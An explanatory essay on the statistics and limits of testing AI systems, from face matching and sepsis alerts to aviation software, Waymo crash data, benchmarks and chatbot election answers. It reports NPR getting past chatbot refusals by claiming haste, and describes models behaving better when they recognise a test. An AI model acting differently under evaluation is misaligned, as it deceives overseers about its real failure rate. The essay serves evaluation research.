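At a threshold of 0.80, the average false match rate was 2.7 per cent, but the rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but made misses more common for some groups than others. The software then found 97.9 per cent of the Asian people in the database, 91.3 per cent of the White people and 86.9 per cent of the Black people. The two errors also harm different people. A false match can make a suspect of someone whose custody photograph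 is in the database, but it doesn't affect the unknown person in the picture.

The test shows clear differences between groups but gives less precise rates for each. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their true false-match rate at 0.80 could plausibly be from 5 to 15 per cent. The absence of false matches at 0.90 is also weaker evidence than 3,914 searches would suggest, because the searches used several pictures of each volunteer. By the rule of three, that many independent searches without an error would give an upper bound of 0.08 per cent on the false-match rate, but counting each of the 401 people once gives a bound of about 0.7 per cent.

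The rates may not hold in police work either. The volunteers' faces were large and in focus, while police often search with images from security cameras or doorbells. The real database holds about 19 million custody images, which gives each search many more chances of a false match.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches for people who are in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where false matches are unequal. The Home Office also says that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match. These checks probably prevent many wrongful investigations, but the laboratory didn't test them, so its results don't include an error rate for the whole process.

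The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says can run at settings that produce no significant differences between groups. The tested software dates from 2020, and its maker had since updated it several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces had successfully argued for keeping the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

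### Testing at each site

The obvious remedy is to test a system wherever people will use it, as Wong and colleagues recommend for the sepsis program. But a hospital needs about 370 patients with sepsis to estimate a sensitivity of around 60 per cent to within five percentage points. At the average sepsis rate in the four health systems, it would have to follow more than 11,000 encounters to find that many patients, which might take a small hospital years.

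A local test can also become outdated. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of X-rays from the same institution. The network scored 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which continued until January 2022.

If a network relies on a scanner's marks to predict disease, a local test gives the right error rate for a hospital as long as the marks keep predicting disease there. That error rate may no longer be right after the hospital buys a new scanner, so local testing works best when combined with a way to detect changes in the inputs.

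### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A second program can measure how much each new input differs from the training data and send the most unusual ones to a person. But the network doesn't always get unfamiliar inputs wrong. The detector might flag every X-ray from a new hospital, including the many that the network would read correctly. It might also miss inputs that cause errors. A detector that checks color and firmness separately would accept a red, hard peach because the training data included both red peaches and hard ones. Similarly, an X-ray of a collapsed lung without a tube may look ordinary.

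The detector is also a classifier, with false alarms and misses. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 pictures are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the rest. It sends a radiologist 585 pictures, only 90 of which are unfamiliar, and misses the other 10 unfamiliar ones. Staff who find nothing unusual in about 85 per cent of the flagged pictures may stop looking carefully.

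Measuring the detector's 90 per cent is harder than measuring the network's accuracy, because nobody has a representative sample of unexpected inputs. Testers have to use substitutes, such as pictures from another hospital or artificially blurred ones. A detector that catches all of those may still miss images from a new type of scanner. Some researchers first check their detectors on known problems. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that had to pass such a check before the researchers used them to look for shortcuts in four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. In one collection, the researchers found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast.

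### Monitoring and retesting

Drift monitoring checks for changes across many inputs instead of evaluating each one. The probability of meeting an input x whose right answer is y is P(x)·P(y|x), where P(x) is how common the input is and P(y|x) is how often y is right for it. Software can track P(x) without the right answers, for example by comparing this month's patients with last year's. This comparison can't detect a change in P(y|x). If a new illness produces the same symptoms as an old one, the inputs may look the same while the right diagnosis changes.

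Input monitoring can still give useful warnings. Shakhovska and colleagues built a monitor that uses only unlabelled inputs. On texts about climate change, its signal had a rank correlation of 0.90 with a model's later errors, up to six years ahead. The monitor therefore put periods in nearly the right order from better to worse, but rank correlation doesn't measure how well it could predict the error rate in each period.

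Measuring the error rate itself requires a steady supply of correct answers to compare with the system's. A clinic that checks 100 cases a month will find four or more errors in about one month in seven even if the true rate stays at 2 per cent, so it can't quickly tell whether the rate has doubled. The correct answers may also arrive late, as in the Swedish mammography trial, where it took two years to find out about interval cancers.

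A system can change the answers used to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other things, a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alarm that prompts a doctor to order both therefore makes it more likely that the alarm will be counted as correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers say this kind of drift has no standard solution.

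Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that test evidence is no longer valid once the system or its operating conditions change materially. They want operators to record every change and retest the parts it affects. Refusing all updates would avoid retesting, but it can leave an inferior system in service, as with the 2020 face-matching software.

### Why testers could find these failures

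In all three cases, the testers had right answers to compare with the outputs: radiologists' reports for the X-rays, clinical criteria for sepsis, and the volunteers' identities for the face searches. Despite the dispute over when sepsis begins, researchers could apply a stated definition to thousands of records and count the cases the system missed.

Relins and Birks argue that when narrow systems perform the same task, findings from one deployment carry over to others. In the X-ray and sepsis studies, error rates varied widely between hospitals, which suggests that this is too optimistic about error rates. The testing method does carry over, because a second hospital can use the same definition of sepsis and count its own errors. A reusable test is a smaller advantage over general-purpose models than dependable performance would be, and it helps only if somebody runs it and shares the results.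 Police had been able to search the national database by face since 2013, and the Home Office commissioned the laboratory's test in winter 2023. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before.

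## How much evidence do rare, catastrophic failures demand?

A network that misreads one X-ray in a hundred makes enough errors for testers to count. But some failures need to be so rare that no test of reasonable length would include one, even if the task is narrow and everyone agrees on the right answers. In civil aviation, the usual target for a failure that could destroy an aircraft is less than one per billion flight hours.

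### A billion hours

The target is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. An airliner also has many systems that could each cause a crash, so the risks add up.

If a system's true failure rate were 10⁻⁹ per hour, a single unit running continuously would take a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, on average to fail once. By the rule of three, testers need 3 billion hours without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. That is about 342,000 years for one unit, or 342 years for a thousand units running at once.

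In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli started from a stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a single unit to fail, or 114 years for the first failure if they ran 10,000 units at once. Butler and Finelli add that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

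The length of the test also depends on how often the system acts. A flight-control computer that handles ten inputs a second gets 360,000 in ten hours, so the chance of failure on each one must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system that handles one input a day can meet the same target with a much higher failure rate per input. If testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, testing this system would take only about 1.3 years. But systems that act less often usually take longer to process each input, and somebody has to check whether each answer is right.

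Computers have since become much faster, so far longer simulated tests are possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this but point out that the simulator and the program that marks the answers then become the main sources of doubt. For a network that reads camera images, a million simulated landings in fog are useful evidence only if the simulated fog affects the network as real fog does.

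### Fixing faults and combining programs

Fixing each fault as it is found and extrapolating from the improvement can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to fix 23 faults to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. They cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

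Any repair can also introduce a new fault, especially when developers retrain a neural network, so the hours of testing before the repair are weaker evidence about the repaired network.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three programs for the same task and let the majority decide. But programs don't fail independently, so testers can't calculate how often two will fail together just by measuring how often each one fails. If failures were independent and each program failed on one input in a million, at least two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would produce. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every team.

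A long test can easily miss this dependence. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures are a thousand times as common as independence implies, yet a 100-year test would probably not include one. Training neural networks on similar data adds another source of dependence, because they tend to learn the same faint patterns.

### What prior evidence can add

People who approve a system usually know something about it besides its test results, such as who built it and how. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to work out how much this knowledge can help. This approach treats a probability as a degree of belief and updates it with evidence.

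They begin with an observer who has no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should believe that the system will run for another t hours without one with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without failing therefore has a one-half chance of running for that long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a million more is about 0.1 per cent.

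An observer who already trusts the system can reach a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion rests mostly on the earlier trust. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours, and the system has passed a 1,000-hour test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who concludes that the system meets this requirement must have put the chance of its running that long at 45.8 per cent before the test, so the test raised it by about four percentage points.

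A development method with a good record could justify some of that trust. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the probability that the next system will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that probability is 92 per cent, which is far too low for an aircraft's flight controls. The formula also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good way to measure how closely software systems resemble each other.

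Mechanical engineers can also gain confidence by making a beam stronger than it needs to be and by assuming that a beam which survives a heavy load will survive a light one. Software often has no equivalent of a heavier load, because it fails on particular combinations of events. Neural networks have the same weakness. For example, tiny changes to an image of a panda can make a classifier label it a gibbon. A mathematical proof can replace some testing, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

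None of this rules out extremely reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that nobody could have been confident of such reliability before the switches had been in use for a long time. In 2011 they also rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that other writers had attributed to them. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

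Regulators have nevertheless approved a great deal of aircraft software. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aviation's software standards deliberately avoid numerical failure rates and instead require more rigorous development for functions whose failure would do more harm. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice doesn't guarantee a very low failure rate, and that there is little hard evidence on how much it helps. Some of their readers concluded instead that regulators are right not to ask for a failure rate that nobody can demonstrate.

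The standards' approach is harder to defend for neural networks than for ordinary software, because reviewers can't trace a network's parameters back to written requirements. Pai expects regulators to require both rigorous development and numerical targets for learned components. A network may then have to meet a numerical target that the conventional software alongside it does not.

### What 271 million miles can show

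Self-driving cars have a less demanding target, because human drivers have far more fatal accidents per hour than airliners do. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to support various claims about their safety:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
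|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate lower than that of human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row gives the distance at which the test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that their cars were safe by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's self-driving fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles.

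By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that, by the company's comparison, they had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, or 82 per cent fewer. These figures imply about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. With that many crashes, chance alone would shift the reduction by only two or three percentage points. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, adds that the difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

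The 271 million miles are more than any distance in the table's injuries column but less than any in its deaths column. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the 95 per cent upper bound on their fatality rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. The bound would be 1.75 with one death and 2.32 with two. So whatever the number of deaths, the record can't show with 95 per cent confidence that the cars' fatality rate is below the 2013 human rate.

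The injury figures still make a lower fatality rate likely. Waymo reports an even larger reduction in serious crashes, 95 per cent, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). But inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no more likely to be fatal than a human driver's. Direct evidence may come soon. If the true fatality rate is 82 per cent below the human one, the cars would have a nearly 80 per cent chance of driving about 435 million miles with at most one death, which would be enough to show that their rate is lower.

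The size of the reduction also depends on the comparison. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, while Kalra and Paddock's national rate is 0.77 reported injuries per million. Much of this difference is probably justified, because Waymo drives mainly in cities, where crashes are more frequent, and because many injuries go unreported. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large reduction. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. There is good evidence that the cars crash less often than people do where they operate, but the exact percentage is less certain.

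An average over all those miles reveals little about rare conditions. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone, and one tried to get past police cars that were holding up traffic. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended driverless freeway trips across the country. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so these failures don't appear in the injury statistics. If closures like this made up one mile in 100,000, the whole record would include about 2,700 miles of them. Even if the cars made no mistakes over that distance, we could conclude only that they fail less than once every 900 miles in such conditions.

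Waymo could collect this much evidence only because regulators let it carry passengers before anyone had demonstrated a low fatality rate. Kalra and Paddock had recommended a similar approach, using pilot programmes and rules that change as results arrive. This approach requires the public to accept some unknown risk at the start, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that whether to accept it should be a political decision.

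### Declaring and dividing the operating domain

Engineers can avoid some rare conditions by excluding them from the operating domain. A car's domain might cover city streets but not freeways with roadworks. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes a domain as a list of parameters with permitted ranges, plus the relationships between them. A safe landing speed, for example, depends on the weather and visibility. Experts can often set the ranges but can rarely foresee all the relationships.

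Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, therefore build the domain from recorded operating conditions. Each recorded condition i gets a function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at that condition and falls towards zero as x moves away from it. They combine the functions into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))·(1 − α₂(x))·…·(1 − α_N(x))

A condition counts as part of the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The threshold is set using held-out recorded conditions, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of the conditions that truly belong.

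Redness and softness were equal in all of the fruit packer's recorded peaches, so the red, hard peach is far from all of them and gets a low score. The method's advantage is that it excludes this peach, which a domain defined as "redness from 0 to 1 and softness from 0 to 1" would include. But the method also excludes harmless conditions that nobody has recorded, and a network can still be wrong about a condition close to the recorded ones.

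Software can calculate such a score during operation and hand over control when the system leaves its domain. This helps only if there is a safe fallback, and an aircraft can't stop in the air the way a car can usually pull over.

Inside the domain, a single failure rate can hide dangerous weak spots. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the domain into situations and estimate a failure rate for each. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations. They collect evidence partly in "shadow mode", in which the network processes real inputs but its outputs control nothing. They also calculate the uncertainty of each estimate as W/(n + W), where n is the number of observations in that situation and W is usually 2 for a yes-or-no outcome. After 9,998 observations on clear days, the uncertainty is 0.0002. After eight on windy, rainy nights, it is 0.2, so engineers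 can see where they need more data. When they applied the method to a network that detects people in road scenes, they found situations where it performed poorly and gaps in the data that a single rate had concealed.

The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation. This is more plausible when situations are narrow, but then there are many more of them to test. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, and showing an error rate below one in a thousand in each would take about 3 million cases in total, all without an error.

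### Limiting what the network controls

Engineers can also design the larger system so that a network's failure is less serious, which relaxes the target. Pai describes a network that looks for "no entry" signs in camera images while an aircraft is taxiing. The pilot is responsible for seeing the signs, and the network only supports an alert in case the pilot is distracted. Losing the alert counts as a minor failure, for which aviation rules allow a rate of one in a thousand flight hours. Pai divides this allowance among the parts of the system and arrives at a target for the network of 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight. By the rule of three, testers could demonstrate that rate with 15,000 failure-free flights, which is a large but feasible test.

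The system examines 12 images before deciding whether there is a sign. The images show the same sign in the same light, so dirt that hides the sign in one probably hides it in the others. Treating the images as independent could therefore be as misleading as the calculation for three separately written programs. If the network missed the sign in 40 per cent of images and one detection were enough, assuming independence would give a failure rate of only about one in 60,000 signs. Testers should count each approach to a sign as one case.

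The relaxed target also depends on the pilot continuing to watch for signs. If the system braked automatically, or pilots came to rely on the alert, a missed sign would be more dangerous and the target would have to be stricter.

The nuclear industry has gone further in limiting its dependence on software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who need a lower risk have to add a separate safety mechanism. That mechanism should be simple and as independent of the software as possible, because it would add much less protection if both tended to fail together.

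### Europe's plans for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is trying to turn these practices into rules. In 2024, it published the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. Examples include landing guidance from camera images, automatic taxiing, and detecting damage in aircraft parts. The paper describes what EASA expects to require, but following it does not guarantee approval.

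Its central idea is learning assurance, which extends the rigour of conventional software development to data and training. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it wants. Developers have to define the system's requirements and operating domain, control how they collect and label data, and show that the data are representative. They then have to test the trained network's performance and robustness, keep track of versions, monitor the system in use, and link all of this to the aircraft's safety assessment. The amount of evidence required depends on the risk and how far people rely on the system. If someone independently checks all of a tool's outputs, the tool may need no separate approval. But EASA warns that a human included in the process needs a realistic role, training and a way to take over.

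Learning assurance addresses several reasons well-tested networks fail, especially unrepresentative data and unannounced changes, but demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ still takes billions of hours of evidence. Pai also finds that current guidance doesn't explain how to turn a safety target for an aircraft into performance requirements for a network.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. On 3 June 2026, it proposed a third issue of its concept paper and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent.

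This work has so far dealt little with large language models. The 2024 paper classes them as "hybrid AI", which it leaves for later, and limits its guidance to more conventional machine learning. EASA's announcement of the third issue doesn't mention them. EASA's paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities mentions them only as one of the emerging technologies to be discussed at a conference in September 2026.

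## Why does the same test prove less about a general-purpose model?

The arithmetic of testing is the same for a general-purpose model as for the networks in EASA's examples, which each have one job, such as detecting damage in aircraft parts. If a language model answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is 0.1 per cent for questions chosen in the same way. But when a model has no single job, it is harder to say which population the questions came from and what counts as a mistake.

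### Counting possible prompts

Testers can bound the error rate of an image classifier with a few thousand pictures, even though these are a tiny share of the possible images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 possible levels for each value, has more than 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments has far fewer possible prompts of a thousand fragments, about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. The number of possible prompts therefore doesn't explain why the same test proves less about a language model.

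They can do this because the calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. Nearly all possible images are meaningless speckle that no clinic's camera will produce. If testers choose people at random from a clinic's patients, the sample represents the pictures the clinic will take, as long as its patients and cameras stay roughly the same.

A general-purpose model in open use lacks a stable population of this kind, and for many requests it also lacks a specification. All five conditions for a valid test become harder to meet, as a comparison with the IDx-DR eye-disease trial shows:

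| Condition | IDx-DR trial | General-purpose model in open use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed task | Detect more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy | Whatever users ask for |
| Agreed right answer | Majority vote of three experienced readers | Clear for some requests, disputed or undefined for others |
| Representative sample | Adults with diabetes at ten primary care practices | Usually questions that benchmark makers wrote or collected |
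| Unseen cases | New patients, with results withheld from the developer | Often published questions, which may be in the training data |
| Frozen system | Software locked before the trial | Model, instructions, tools and web sources that can each change |

### Tasks without a settled right answer

Developers of a narrow system choose its task before training, but Relins and Birks point out that developers of language models train them to reproduce the statistical structure of text rather than to do a particular task. A police officer can then have the model summarise a witness statement by writing a prompt. Nobody has to collect examples with correct answers first, so there may never be any to test the model on.

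A correct summary is also harder to define. Many wordings can be faithful to the statement, and a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, for example by leaving out that the witness saw the suspect from 80 metres away. Relins and Birks argue that a usable output has to get the facts right, leave out nothing important, frame the material suitably and stay relevant, and that the weight of each requirement varies with the task and the user.

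Suppose graders read 1,000 summaries and agree that 940 are good and 10 are bad, but disagree about the other 50. The share of bad summaries is then between 1 and 6 per cent, depending on the standard. Grading 100,000 summaries would give a more precise figure for each standard but would not remove the gap between the strictest and the most lenient.

Even automatic tests can miss part of what users want. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein, who had models write programs because software can automatically test whether a program works. Programs that passed these tests were often still unfit for use. Bias is also harder to test for in free text. Testers can compare a face matcher's false match rates between ethnic groups, but a free-text judgement about a suspect has no error rate to compare.

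Pan and colleagues propose a specification that covers reasoning as well as answers. They would count a correct answer as a failure if the model reached it through unsound steps, and a referral to a person as a success if the model made it because it lacked evidence. A tester who checks only final answers could therefore get a different failure rate from the same outputs. The steps probably matter to an engineer who will reuse the reasoning in another design, but they may not matter to someone who wants a phone number.

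Relins and Birks make an argument about policing and don't measure how many requests lack an agreed answer. Many requests do have one, such as a question about the deadline for registering to vote, and testers can still measure a model's errors on those.

### What a benchmark score measures

Because nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, developers mostly test it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks used to compare models. A benchmark is usually named after something broader than its questions cover. GSM8K, for example, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, but it consists of school math word problems, and software marks an answer right if it exactly matches the stored one. How well a test measures the ability or property it is named after is called its construct validity.

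In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks, meaning whether each benchmark measures what it is meant to. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, used a language model to screen the likely candidates, and had 29 experts review the papers that remained. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, especially for properties such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-life tasks, and only 53 per cent of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity.

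Their findings on sampling bear most directly on confidence bounds. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about two percentage points. But that margin assumes the questions are a random sample from some larger set. Only 17 per cent of the benchmarks used random sampling, and 7 per cent used nothing else. Another 12 per cent relied entirely on easily available data. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare their results.

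Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark made from a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't show how it would handle larger numbers. Adding a thousand questions from the same exam would shrink the margin of error without fixing this. A score can also understate a model's ability. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a particular format, and a correct answer in the wrong format can lose marks.

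These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out work published after 2024 and companies' private tests. It shows that many benchmark scores don't support a confidence bound, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong. A benchmark with a poor sample may still rank models in the right order.

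### Small changes in the question

Human exams rarely ask the same question in several wordings, because a student who knows the answer can usually give it however the question is worded. Bean and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to minor variations in a prompt. This makes a benchmark with only one wording per question harder to interpret.

Two models can both score 90 per cent on such a benchmark but fail in different ways. The first answers nine in ten wordings of every question correctly, while the second answers every wording of 90 per cent of the questions correctly and no wording of the rest. If testers ask each question in ten wordings, the first model will get all ten right for only about 35 per cent of the questions, assuming its errors are independent, and the second will do so for 90 per cent. Users of the first model could catch many errors by rephrasing the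 question, but users of the second would get the same wrong answer each time. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model succeeds on all of several attempts alongside its average score, which would reveal the difference.

A chatbot's answer can depend as much on the earlier conversation as on the wording of a prompt, so a test that sends only one message can miss failures. McQue (2026) reported on chatbots for the US broadcaster NPR before the midterm elections, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), NPR posed as three different voters and asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York. All five declined at first, so a test that stopped after one message would have recorded no failures. NPR got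 around most of the refusals by adding that the user was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, four of the five chatbots gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters, but none did so for the independent voter.

OpenAI objected that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response doesn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair reason not to treat four out of five as a failure rate, though the experiment did show that the refusals were easy to overcome. To estimate a rate, testers would have to sample whole conversations, including what users reveal about themselves and what they write after a refusal. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu describes researchers who are studying such differences but consider it too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy.

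### Questions seen in training

Language models learn from text, much of it from the internet, where many benchmarks are also published. If the training text contains test questions or their answers, which researchers call contamination, a model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out.

Suppose 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions were in a model's training text. If the model gets 99 per cent of those right and 70 per cent of the others, it will score 78.7 per cent, although its accuracy on new questions of the same kind is 70 per cent. The usual margin of error would be less than three points, so the reported interval would not include 70 per cent.

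Bean and colleagues found that 43 per cent of the benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 38 per cent used human exams or other existing sources. They warn that reuse makes contamination more likely. Searching the training text for exact copies helps but can miss translations and paraphrases, and outside testers usually can't search that text. Developers also use benchmark scores to decide which changes to keep. A score can therefore rise through selection even if no question has leaked, as in the example of a company that tried 100 networks on the same 300 cases.

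Testers can avoid much of this by writing new questions and keeping them private. But they have to repeat the work for each new model, because a developer who has processed the questions once could use them in later training.

### Tests that a model can recognise

New questions may still differ from ordinary use in ways that affect the model. The *International AI Safety Report* from Bengio and colleagues describes signs that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. This can happen without anything like an intention to deceive. Test prompts are often tidier than real ones or describe contrived situations, and training can make a model's behaviour depend on such cues, just as it made X-ray networks depend on signs of which hospital an image came from.

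If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will underestimate its failure rate in use. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 2 per cent of ordinary conversations, but in only 0.1 per cent of conversations that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60 per cent of the test conversations, the expected result is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 2, or 0.86 per cent, which is less than half the rate in use. Adding more test conversations of the same kind would make testers more confident in this estimate but would not correct it.

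This problem is harder to fix than ordinary distribution shift, which a hospital can often correct by collecting local cases. Here the tester must collect cases that resemble real use and also hide every sign of the test, and a more capable model may detect signs that the tester has overlooked.

### A product with many moving parts

A chatbot's answers depend on more than its parameters. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The result is wrong even though no single component appears to have failed. If the company replaces the document, the assistant's error rate changes even though the model is the same. Pan and colleagues therefore want a retest when the prompts, tools or documents change, as well as when the parameters do.

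Outside testers may be unable to keep all these parts fixed. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* describes a study of Google's AI answers to voters' questions. Around 2 February 2026, during the study, Google's product began replacing some of its written summaries with lists of links. The change varied by topic and seemed more pronounced for elections. An average over the whole study would combine results from two versions of the product, and the earlier one is no longer available.

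Repeating a test can at least show when a model's answers change. Fortune (2025) reports that MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen leading language models almost daily from July 2024 until the US election in November, and collected more than 16 million responses. Because the questions were repeated, the responses are not 16 million independent cases, and they give far better evidence about how answers change over time than about how the models would answer other questions.

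### The voting test of October 2026

Voting rules should be a good subject for testing chatbots, because election officials publish the right answers. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that the rules differ between states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. This makes the questions harder, but a grader with the right official page can usually tell whether a date is correct.

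Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports on a test that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned. Researchers asked seven AI products about 63 close races and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9 per cent could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. The rate of wrong or outdated answers was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

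Anthropic, which makes Claude, questioned whether the researchers had tested the product that voters use. According to Bot Mutiny, an Anthropic spokesperson said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because part of the research was done through an API, an interface that developers use to build a model into their software. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the website and found them comparable.

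Anthropic is right that the test has a gap, but that isn't evidence that the website does better. The nonprofit's comparison is relevant evidence, but it was internal, so outsiders can't judge how small a difference it could have detected. If the true error rates were 33 per cent through the API and 20 per cent on the website, testers would need about 180 independent questions on each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Questions about several races in one state wouldn't all be independent, because the same voting rules apply to them.

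The API result also matters because a company that builds a voter-information service through the API gets the system the researchers tested, whatever safeguards the website has. Even a perfect score on the website would be little evidence of how well that company's service would work.

The researchers took their prompts, word for word, from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions. That public source is sensible, and probably a good one for Google's own search products, but people may write differently to a chatbot and add details about their situation. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had recently updated Claude's default instructions to improve its responses to requests for voting advice, and that Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, so the October rates may not describe either product in November.

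The results also depend on how the testers classify missing answers. Gardner reports that 32 per cent of Spanish voting questions led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English. A refusal is harmless if it sends the voter to the right office, but it may be as bad as being given the wrong date for someone with an hour left to register.

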